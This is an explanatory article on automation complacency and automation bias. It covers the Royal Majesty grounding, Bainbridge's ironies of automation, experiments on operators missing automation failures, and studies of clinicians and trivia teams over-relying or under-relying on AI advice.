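# Automation complacency and staff turnover: how trust in AI tools changes when experienced operators are replaced

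## What is automation complacency?

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants, because it is usually right, and so to miss its failures or notice them late. Researchers first studied it among pilots and the operators of industrial plants, and they now study it among doctors and other people who work with AI. The problem is worst with reliable systems, because a tool that fails once in three years gives its users little reason to stay alert and almost no practice in noticing failures. Staff turnover complicates this because the people who remember the tool's failures, or who did the job before the tool arrived, eventually leave, and their successors may only ever have seen it work.

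### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The fullest account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

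The ship took its position from GPS, and an autopilot used that position to keep to a programmed track. Less than an hour after the ship left port, the GPS antenna cable came loose. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. Dead reckoning does not account for wind or current, and both were pushing the ship to the west-southwest. The receiver signalled the switch with one second of chirps and the small letters "SOL" and "DR" on its screen. But it was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had never connected an external alarm. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to detect the switch, so it steered by the estimated position as if it were a satellite fix.

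Every hour, as the master required, the officer on watch plotted the ship's position on a chart. But he took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, which also supplied the electronic map, so the plot and the map had to agree. Loran-C, a second instrument that finds a position from radio stations on land, showed the correct position when the ship struck. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two instruments that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking. The officers also relied on an alarm meant to sound when the position data went bad. It compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning, but both were now calculated from the same speed and heading, so they matched.

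Toward evening there was also evidence of the error outside the instruments. The chief officer saw a radar target about when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and assumed it was that buoy without confirming it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer, who relieved him, never found the next buoy but told the master he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights, which were on Nantucket, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The investigators described the crew as "sailing the map display", and by the NTSB's count the crew had failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours.

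The officers' handling of the receiver was complacency in the strict sense. They read it hour after hour, but did not read the two labels on the screen that would have revealed the fault. Their handling of the map was closer to automation bias, which means relying on a decision aid's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. (A decision aid alerts a person to a problem or recommends a decision, but the person has the final say.) Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as the officers did while the position alarm stayed silent. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice, as the chief officer did when he relied on the map to identify the buoy on his radar. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency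 and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

Most definitions of complacency share three features: a person is monitoring an automated system, the monitoring falls below some standard, and performance suffers as a result. The standard can be difficult to set, and a missed failure does not show that the monitoring fell below it. For example, an officer with other duties may properly check a gauge once every ten minutes. If a fault shows for only five minutes, he will miss it about half the time. The standard is easier to state in the case of the Royal Majesty. Ordinary seamanship already required a second source of position, and the letters "DR" stayed on the screen for a day and a half.

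The NTSB's finding of probable cause lists the officers' "overreliance" on the automation, the owner's failure to train them, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the owner, reports that the installer of the equipment had given the ship's original officers an orientation during sea trials, but only the chief officer remained from that group by the time of the grounding. The second officer had joined the company on 1 May. He learned the system from manuals and colleagues, in routine conditions, and had been standing watches alone for just under three weeks. His inexperience does not fully explain the grounding, because the chief officer, who had received the orientation and spent 30 of the previous 36 months on that bridge, accepted the wrong buoy.

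Accidents like this still happen. In 2022, a faulty GPS unit nearly ran the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar aground in the Great Barrier Reef before a marine pilot stepped in, according to The Maritime Executive's *Overreliance on GPS Nearly Caused Grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024). When the cruise ship Radiance of the Seas struck a pier in Alaska, the NTSB again found overreliance, this time on an inaccurate electronic chart.

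### Trust, reliance and how to measure them

Trust is a person's attitude or expectation that a tool will perform well. Reliance is what the person observably does: accepting the tool's output, or leaving a task to it. For a long time, many researchers measured trust and drew conclusions about reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice, explains why this does not work. A person may trust a tool highly without ever having assessed its advice, or distrust it and rely on it anyway because there is no alternative. The Royal Majesty's officers believed that GPS was better than any other position instrument aboard. A questionnaire would presumably have recorded high trust, but it would not have shown which of them ever looked at the Loran-C.

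Researchers still usually measure trust with questionnaires, since it is hard to learn about an attitude without asking. To measure reliance, they need to observe behaviour. One approach is to record whether, and how often, people check the raw data or a second instrument before accepting what the tool shows. This comes closest to measuring complacency itself, because it can reveal poor monitoring even when nothing fails.

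The other approach is to check whether participants change their decisions after seeing the AI's advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments used a sequence of this kind, in which the participant decides alone, sees the advice, then decides again. The first decision is needed because a radiologist who agrees with the AI may have been about to give the same answer anyway. Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. When the correct answer is known, the experimenter can identify over-reliance in participants who switch from a right answer to wrong advice, and under-reliance in those who start with a wrong answer and reject correct advice.

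Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a user checks an aid. Suppose the aid is right in 95 cases out of 100 and the user accepts every answer. The user scores 95%, perhaps better than he would manage alone, but catches none of the five errors. Raees and Papangelis make the same point in general terms, describing such a user as merely complying. Of the 22 experiments in their review, 20 used novices, which limits what the review can show about experienced staff.

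Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a tool and the tool's actual reliability. It is often a good goal, but trust that is right on average can still fail to help a person notice when the tool has failed. On the Royal Majesty, the GPS had worked well for three and a half years. The officers' high trust matched that record, but not the state of the receiver on the voyage when it failed.

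### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Twelve years before the grounding, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the position the ship's officers would be in. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) was mainly about process plants, where operators control continuous industrial processes, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Both jobs require abilities that people acquire by running the process themselves, which is the work that the automation has taken away.

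Operators who only monitor an automated process can lose the skills they need to take it over. When an experienced operator moves a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, whereas an inexperienced operator's output swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so Bainbridge noted that a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". That operator has to take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Their knowledge of the process suffers too, because people retrieve from memory what they use often and learn what works by trying it and seeing the result. They also need to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process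 was doing, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

Monitoring is no easier, since experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace constant watching, but someone must then notice when the alarm is broken. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The hourly fixes on the Royal Majesty are a fair example. A more basic problem arises when a plant uses a computer because it decides faster and on more information than a human can. The operator cannot check each decision as it is made, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

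She recommended that operators practice by hand or on a simulator, and concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's 1983 paper includes one remark directly about turnover. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of the time, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Deskilling is losing a skill because a tool now does the work, while never-skilling is failing to acquire the skill because the tool was already doing that part when one learned the job. If newcomers also rely on the tool more than the people they replace, the workplace's average reliance will rise even though no individual has changed, which is a composition effect. The concern about later generations was a forecast, made in a short paper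 that drew on a handful of studies, and attempts to measure the loss of skill came later.

### Objections to the concepts

Some safety researchers think that "complacency" explains nothing. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used it as their main example of a folk model, an explanation that sounds right to everybody but can't be tested. They argued that the word replaces one label with another without analysing the behaviour, that no observation could show the explanation to be false, and that people apply it to situations for which it was never meant. After an accident, the reasoning easily becomes circular: the officers missed the letters on the screen because they were complacent, and we know they were complacent because they missed the letters. An investigator who is satisfied with that answer may never ask why the warning lasted one second.

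Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 in defence of three related concepts: situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation. They cited many experiments and argued that researchers can measure these things separately from the performance they are supposed to explain. Complacency is not one of the three, but the same defence can be made for it. If an experimenter decides beforehand how often people should check and then records how often they do, poor checking is measured separately from the performance it is meant to explain, so the explanation is not circular. That seems a good answer for laboratory studies. It is a much weaker answer for accident reports, where the objection still has force because usually nobody recorded the checks and the investigator already knows the outcome.

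More recently, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers have made well-calibrated trust the goal in settings where the idea does not apply. Saying that trust matches a tool's reliability requires a known right answer, a stable benchmark, and a decision whose options and aims are already settled. Decision theorists call such problems "small-world". Many real decisions are "large-world", meaning that the person does not know all the options or consequences and may still be working out what she wants.

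Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the shorter path. She takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool was justified on which path was shorter, but that was the wrong thing to ask about, and perhaps she should have turned back or waited. Benk and Sokol add that using the tool can change a person's goals, which shifts the benchmark that calibration depends on. They also recognize a problem with their alternative, which is to judge a decision by its process rather than its outcome, since few people would call the hiker's choice a success.

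Benk and Sokol's argument is conceptual, with no new data, and they do not claim that trust is irrelevant. The argument does not apply to the Royal Majesty, because a ship has one true position and the officers could have found it. It applies more to medicine, which they name among the fields where researchers have stretched the idea. Someone can later establish whether a scan shows a fracture, but there may be no such answer to whether a frail patient should have an operation, and a hospital could not calculate a rate of over-reliance for that decision.

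## Why do people stop checking a tool that is usually right?

In a laboratory experiment, unlike in much of medicine, the researcher decides when the tool will fail and always knows the right answer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, used such an experiment to produce what they called the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people worked at a flight simulation on a PC. They managed fuel and kept a drifting marker on target by hand, while an automatic routine watched the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. Sometimes the routine missed a malfunction, and the participant had to notice and step in.

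For some participants, the percentage of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant through all four half-hour sessions, at either a high or a low level. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. Participants with the constant routine detected 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the changing routine detected 82%. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly every malfunction the routine missed, whether or not its reliability varied.

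So the participants missed the failures because they had other things to do, not because the failures were hard to see or because half an hour was too long to watch. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude from the wider literature that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

On the attention account, a person has a limited amount of attention to divide among tasks. If she neglects the tracking, she sees the marker drift off target within seconds, but nothing happens if she neglects the gauges while the routine is working. Glancing at the gauges also takes a moment away from tracking, so she looks at them less. Usually no harm follows, which makes her more likely to do the same next time. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012)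 describes this as a self-reinforcing loop in which correct output raises trust, trust reduces the effort people put into checking, and people keep checking less because no harm follows.

People seem less likely to stop checking a routine when its reliability keeps changing. The number of failures alone can't explain the result, because the changing routine alternated between the same two reliability levels as the constant ones, so its average reliability was about the same. The 33% for the constant condition also includes people whose routine was poor from beginning to end and who had good reason to be suspicious of it.

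A routine that misses malfunctions throughout an experiment is still a poor model of a GPS receiver that works for three and a half years. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman ran an experiment closer to the GPS case, in which the automation failed only once. People who had other tasks to do by hand were again more likely to miss the failure, and they missed it more often when it came late in the session than early.

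Metzger and Parasuraman, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), used eye tracking to record where experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers looked during a simulation, which a count of missed failures can't show. The controllers had a decision aid that warned of conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to come too close to each other. When the aid failed to warn of a conflict, the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar display less than those who found it. This is good support for the attention account because these were professionals doing a version of their own job, but it is only a correlation. A controller who has half noticed something odd will look at the radar more, so detecting the conflict may have caused some of the extra looking.

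### Looking without seeing

In 1997, Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people miss failures only because they are looking elsewhere. They superimposed the automated gauges on the tracking display. People still missed the failures, even though anyone doing the tracking had the gauges in view the whole time.

The most detailed evidence comes from Berlin, where Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to look after the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. The system automatically kept oxygen, cabin pressure, temperature and other conditions within limits until something broke, such as a valve or a sensor. Each student then had to work out what had broken and order the right repair. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. Fourteen students did all this unaided. The other 42 had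 a decision aid that named the fault. For some of them it also listed the steps to take, and for others it carried out those steps once the student confirmed the diagnosis.

Each instrument reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, then remained visible for ten seconds, so the researchers could record which readings each student had opened before accepting a diagnosis. They had also worked out beforehand which readings were needed to confirm each fault. The students had trained for hours and passed a test on the system, and the researchers had warned them that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it.

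After 18 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. The fault was not especially difficult, since 13 of the 14 unaided students diagnosed it correctly. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see the error.

The students' earlier behaviour would not have shown who would accept the wrong diagnosis. While the aid was right, the students opened about 93% of the necessary readings on average, and this did not decline over time. They did open fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, which seems a sensible way to save effort. Those who would later accept the wrong diagnosis also spent as long on each reading as those who would later reject it. The groups differed only once the wrong diagnosis appeared, when the students who caught it began to spend more time on each reading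 while the others carried on at their usual pace. The students who slowed down probably did so because they had spotted the contradiction, so the timing suggests that the others had not spotted it, but does not explain why.

To find out what such people had taken in, the same researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students, first reported in 2010 in *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey). They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had just looked at. Of the 11 students who accepted it, six had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other five had opened everything, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, when it was much lower. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings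 contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway, and he could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking at. The evidence from the second experiment comes from only a handful of people, and asking a student about a reading afterwards cannot fully establish whether she never took it in or later misremembered it. Still, the two experiments are consistent with each other, and Manzey and colleagues cite a similar finding among professionals. In a 2007 simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, pilots looked at the indicator showing their flight management system's mode and then acted as if the system were in a different one.

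The experiments give less support to the idea of a habit that strengthens with every success. Among the students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 after 20 correct ones. With so few students, this difference could be chance. A habit that takes months to form also would not show up in a two-hour experiment.

Complacency is also harder to measure because people can look at a reading without taking it in. The 11 students in the first experiment did everything right if judged only by which readings they opened. Workplaces have the same problem when they require staff to tick a box or initial a form to confirm that they have checked.

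### Effort, authority and shared responsibility

One proposed reason people withdraw attention from the machine's part of the work in particular is to save effort. Mosier and Skitka, who introduced the term automation bias in 1996, wrote that people use the aid's output as a heuristic, or mental shortcut.

The first Berlin experiment offers some support for the idea that people check less when checking is more work. Students completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults, which they could confirm from two readings, and 93.1% for faults that needed three or four. They completed 91.1% for the most complex faults, which also required them to intervene in the system to tell two possible causes apart. Students whose aid carried out the repair for them were the most likely to skip those interventions. Overall, though, the drop in checking is only a few percentage points, much too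 small to account for 18 wrong answers out of 42.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, examined how people use such an aid when they are short of sleep. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, the tired operators checked the aid more carefully, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people check less to save effort. Perhaps they knew they were not at their best and compensated. If so, how carefully people check depends partly on how they judge their own state, and a well-rested person who feels in command of the job may check too little.

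A second explanation is that people trust the machine's judgement more than their own. If this trust made people overrule what they saw, many of those who accept wrong advice should notice the contradiction and side with the machine, but only one person in 11 did that in the second Berlin experiment. Trust could still act earlier, by leading people to expect the instruments to confirm what the aid has told them. Manzey and colleagues thought this kind of confirmation bias unlikely, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. Their second experiment seems to weaken that argument, because three of the four students who misreported what they had seen did so in the aid's favour.

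Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, examines whether people treat an aid as an adviser, whose opinion they weigh against their own, or let its output trigger their response. Participants had to detect conflicts between aircraft using aids of varying reliability. When the aid was wrong, they made more errors than they did with no aid. Evidently, they either didn't form their own opinion before consulting the aid or gave that opinion too little weight.

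The third explanation is shared responsibility. People in groups often work less hard than they would alone, since each can assume that somebody else will deal with the problem, and a person may come to think of an aid as a colleague who is also keeping watch. The direct evidence is thin. If handing over responsibility were the main cause, people whose aid does most of the job should make the most errors. In the first Berlin experiment, the wrong diagnosis fooled six of the 14 students whose aid only named the fault, seven of the 14 whose aid also listed the steps, and five of the 14 whose aid carried them out. These counts show no trend, although groups of 14 could easily be too small to reveal a modest one. Experiments that make people answerable for their decisions test this explanation better, because they change the responsibility without changing the aid.

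These explanations can all be true at once. A person who believes that the aid knows better and that it shares the job with her has two reasons to turn her attention elsewhere. Competition for attention is the best-supported explanation so far, because researchers have made complacency appear and disappear in the laboratory by adding and removing other tasks. The work described here includes no comparable experiments for the other explanations.

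### Is it rational to check less?

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that someone who rarely checks a reliable machine may be using their time well. They judged complacency by comparing how often a person looks with how often an ideal monitor would. The 1993 experiment measured which failures people caught but didn't make that comparison, so it could not settle whether they were complacent. Even its most striking result fits Moray and Inagaki's argument quite well. When watching the gauges is the only task, looking at them takes no time from other work, so a sensible person will watch them constantly.

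A simple formula makes the argument more exact. Let p be the chance that the tool is wrong in a given case, d the chance that the person checking would notice, L the loss if an error gets through, and c the cost of checking. Checking pays if

p × d × L > c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool reads invoices for a firm and gets 1% of them wrong. Each missed error costs the firm $1,000, and each check costs $5 in staff time. A clerk who would notice 80% of the errors saves the firm an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $8 per check, so checking is worth the $5. If she would notice only 30%, she saves $3 per check, and checking is not worth it. Checking breaks even when she notices half the errors.

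Now suppose the tool improves and gets only 0.5% of invoices wrong. Each check by the better clerk now saves the firm an average of $4 but costs $5, so she should stop checking too. With nobody checking, uncaught errors rise from two to five per 1,000 invoices. The firm is still better off, because the combined cost of checks and errors falls from $7,000 to $5,000 per 1,000 invoices. A better tool can therefore lead to more uncaught errors without anyone having been careless, and an investigator who looked only at the errors might well blame complacency.

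*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets a benchmark for how often an ideal monitor would check in the kind of flight simulation used in the 1993 experiment. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks, so it can measure how far people fall short of the best one. The results were mixed when it was applied to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty, which counts against the idea that they were making the best use of their time. But they became more efficient as they went on, whereas someone growing complacent should become less so. The best strategy in this model is the same however reliable the automation is, which is hard to reconcile with the formula above, where p matters a great deal. Whether people count as complacent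 therefore depends on how the model penalizes different ways of dividing attention, which tends to support Moray and Inagaki's complaint.

People also seem to be poor at combining an aid's judgement with their own. The thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* compared participants with the best possible strategy when the aid was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Participants performed better with more accurate aids, but they came closest to the optimum with the least accurate one, and only because the optimal strategy itself changes as an aid gets worse. The task was to make judgements with advice, where inefficiency can mean using the aid too little as well as too much. Even so, the result is difficult to reconcile with the idea that users finely adjust their reliance to a tool's record.

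The Berlin students who looked without seeing are harder for the rational account to explain. Moray and Inagaki's objection concerns how often people look, and these students looked at everything they needed to. In the formula's terms, they incurred c in full, but d had dropped to almost nothing, so they would have done just as well to accept the diagnosis at once and save the time. A defender could reply that close attention also takes effort, and that a quick glance takes less. But a quick glance is worth making only if it catches something, and here it caught nothing on the one occasion that mattered.

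The most serious gap in the formula is that it does not specify whose loss L is. In the example, the firm pays for both the checks and the errors. But suppose the clerk decides for herself whether to check, and the only consequence for her of a wrong payment is an awkward conversation she would pay $100 to avoid. With the original tool, a check is then worth 80 cents to her and takes $5 of her time. She will stop checking, which is sensible for her but loses the firm money. In medicine, the doctor or the hospital bears the cost of checking, while the patient bears most of the loss from an error. If a better tool leads to fewer checks and more uncaught errors, the hospital saves time at the patients' expense.

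Checkers also make mistakes. Suppose the better clerk wrongly rejects one in every 100 invoices the tool read correctly. With the original tool, she catches eight errors in every 1,000 invoices and creates about ten. Whether she is still worth employing depends on the cost of a wrongly rejected invoice, which the formula leaves out.

It also assumes that each case has the same small, independent chance of error, although real failures often come in runs. Once the antenna cable on the Royal Majesty had come loose, every position the receiver gave was unreliable until somebody noticed. A single successful check would have prevented all the later errors, so it was worth far more than one would expect from an average failure rate. One real comparison with the Loran-C on each watch, rather than a check of every reading, would probably have been enough.

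Finally, a person who uses the formula has to know p and d, and may have no good way of learning either. A tool that is wrong 1% of the time will get through 100 cases without an error more than a third of the time, so a newcomer who has seen 100 good results cannot tell whether the tool fails once in 100 cases or almost never. If she isn't checking, she will not hear about errors that cause no immediate trouble. And d can change with practice. Suppose the clerk who notices 80% of errors stops checking for a year while the tool's error rate is at its lowest, and by the end she would notice only 40%. Checking again will then not be worthwhile for her, even if the error rate goes back up to 1%.

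## How often do people follow a tool when it is wrong?

Estimates of how often people follow a tool's mistakes range from under 2% to 100%. Much of the spread arises because some researchers divided the errors by the number of times the tool was wrong, while others divided them by all the decisions people made. The estimates also depend on whether the comparison group had no tool or a better one, and some experiments had no comparison group.

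### Early experiments in simulated cockpits

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported an experiment in which pilots who were used to highly computerized cockpits flew simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. They missed up to 55% of the failures, and all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Many later remembered seeing other signs of a fire that had not been there, much as three of the Berlin students misremembered the nitrogen flow as normal. All the pilots had the automation, so the experiment cannot show how many of the same events they would have missed without it.

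*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared people who had an automated aid with people who did not. She and her colleagues also published the experiment in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Skitka warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

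Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed, on average, 65% of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

These students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. In a questionnaire afterwards, they estimated on average that it gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

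The students with the aid still did better than those without it, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84. They each made about 11 fewer errors than the unaided students on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six more on the 12 where it was wrong. If their behaviour had stayed the same, they would have been better off without the aid only if it had been wrong on more than about one event in five.

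Skitka later gave the task to another 144 students, some working in pairs, and tested several remedies at once. On average, they missed 31% of the unannounced events and followed 54% of the wrong instructions.

### Missing warnings and wrong advice

Wickens and colleagues compared missing advice with wrong advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015). Two groups ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that was correct for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group no advice and the other group wrong advice. A third group worked without an aid throughout. Missing advice made people slower and somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more.

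The result may not hold where people cannot tell that advice is missing. Some aids mark suspicious areas on a mammogram, and an unmarked image can mean either that the breast is healthy or that the aid has missed a cancer. In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (Alberdi et al., 2004), readers without such an aid detected 46% of the cancers it had left unmarked, while readers with the aid detected 21%.

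*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a newer experiment with a similar result. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

In both experiments, readers using the aid detected about half as many cancers as they would have without it. The cancers may well have been difficult, but readers without the aid faced the same ones, so difficulty cannot explain the drop. Perhaps readers assume that an area the aid has not marked is free of cancer. If so, even readers who know that the aid sometimes misses cancers have nothing on the screen to show them which images need a second look.

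### Doctors using current AI

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with predictions from a working AI model, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

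One common DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. In 38 of the 560 estimates with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right the first time followed the AI to a wrong answer. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong followed it to a right one. With numbers this small, the difference could be chance. Overall, the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12 with the AI.

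The 7% and Skitka's 65% can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all 560 estimates. In some of these, the AI could not have turned a right answer into a wrong one, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Skitka divided only by the number of wrong instructions. If she had divided by all 100 events, her 65% would have been about 4%.

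The pathology experiment also measured reliance as a matter of degree. If I is the expert's first estimate, A the AI's prediction and F the final estimate, then

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

Reliance ranges from 0, when the expert keeps the first estimate, to 1, when the expert adopts the AI's prediction. An expert who starts at 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance of 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. The average reliance was 0.51.

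The measure ignores direction, so an expert who moved away from the AI, from 20% down to 10%, would still get a reliance of 0.25. A separate analysis that accounts for direction also found that the experts moved towards the AI, giving its prediction nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. But nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the movement may have occurred because people are often inconsistent when they judge the same image twice.

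Time pressure raised average reliance from 0.48 to 0.54. The experts gave up right answers 19 times in each condition, but when they had only ten seconds, their new estimates were further from the truth, by 28 percentage points on average instead of 19. This fits the attention account fairly well, since a person with ten seconds has little time to form her own estimate and the AI's number is already on the screen.

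Advice from a language model is probably harder to check than a number or a mark on an image because, as Sánchez suggests, checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomized trial of how doctors handle such advice, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

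The doctors given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

These averages cover all six cases, but the advice differed in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors may never have seen the bad advice.

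The comparison group in this trial had good advice, so the gap between the groups combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of right advice. The trial therefore cannot show whether the doctors with flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done alone. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, but that matters little here because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

Some of this deference would occur even if the advice came from a person. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

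### Rejecting a tool that is right

People also reject good advice, and with an accurate tool this can easily be the more common mistake. Suppose a tool is right in 95 cases out of 100, and its user rejects 5% of its right answers and accepts 60% of its wrong ones. The user will reject about five right answers and accept three wrong ones. Judged by the number of mistakes alone, the user's main problem would seem to be under-reliance, even though they accept most of the tool's wrong answers.

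In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) measured how often teams in a trivia tournament were misled by wrong AI answers and how often they failed to benefit from correct ones. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams, and each team picked two AI agents per round from a pool of 16, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. On some questions, the team answered once alone and again after seeing both agents' answers. Over 1,440 such decisions, wrong AI answers misled the teams 1.7% of the time, and the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct AI answer. Players and AI together did better than either did alone.

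Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of the agents agreed with the team's own wrong answer. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but a team that keeps its wrong answer because one agent agrees is also relying too much on that agent. Keeping the answer also isn't foolish when two answers match and only one differs.

Over-reliance was instead more frequent on questions where an agent could answer by itself unless the team had muted it beforehand. On these questions, 73% of the decisions to mute an agent came later than the ideal moment. But Gor and colleagues determined that moment with full knowledge of the questions and how the agent would behave, whereas a real team has to hear some wrong answers before it has a reason to mute an agent.

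In medicine, the most striking sign of under-reliance comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty doctors worked through complex written cases, either with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%, which suggests that the doctors would have done much better to copy its answers. But as Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure why they failed to benefit. Some may have dismissed correct suggestions, while others may have asked poor questions and never seen answers as good as the ones GPT-4 gave alone.

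Under-reliance is also common when the advice comes from other people. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards someone else's estimate, when moving halfway would usually have been reasonable. The pathologists' average reliance of about 0.5, or about halfway towards the AI's estimate, was therefore not excessive in itself. However, they had difficulty telling good predictions from bad ones. They gave poor predictions less weight, but those predictions still shifted their estimates.

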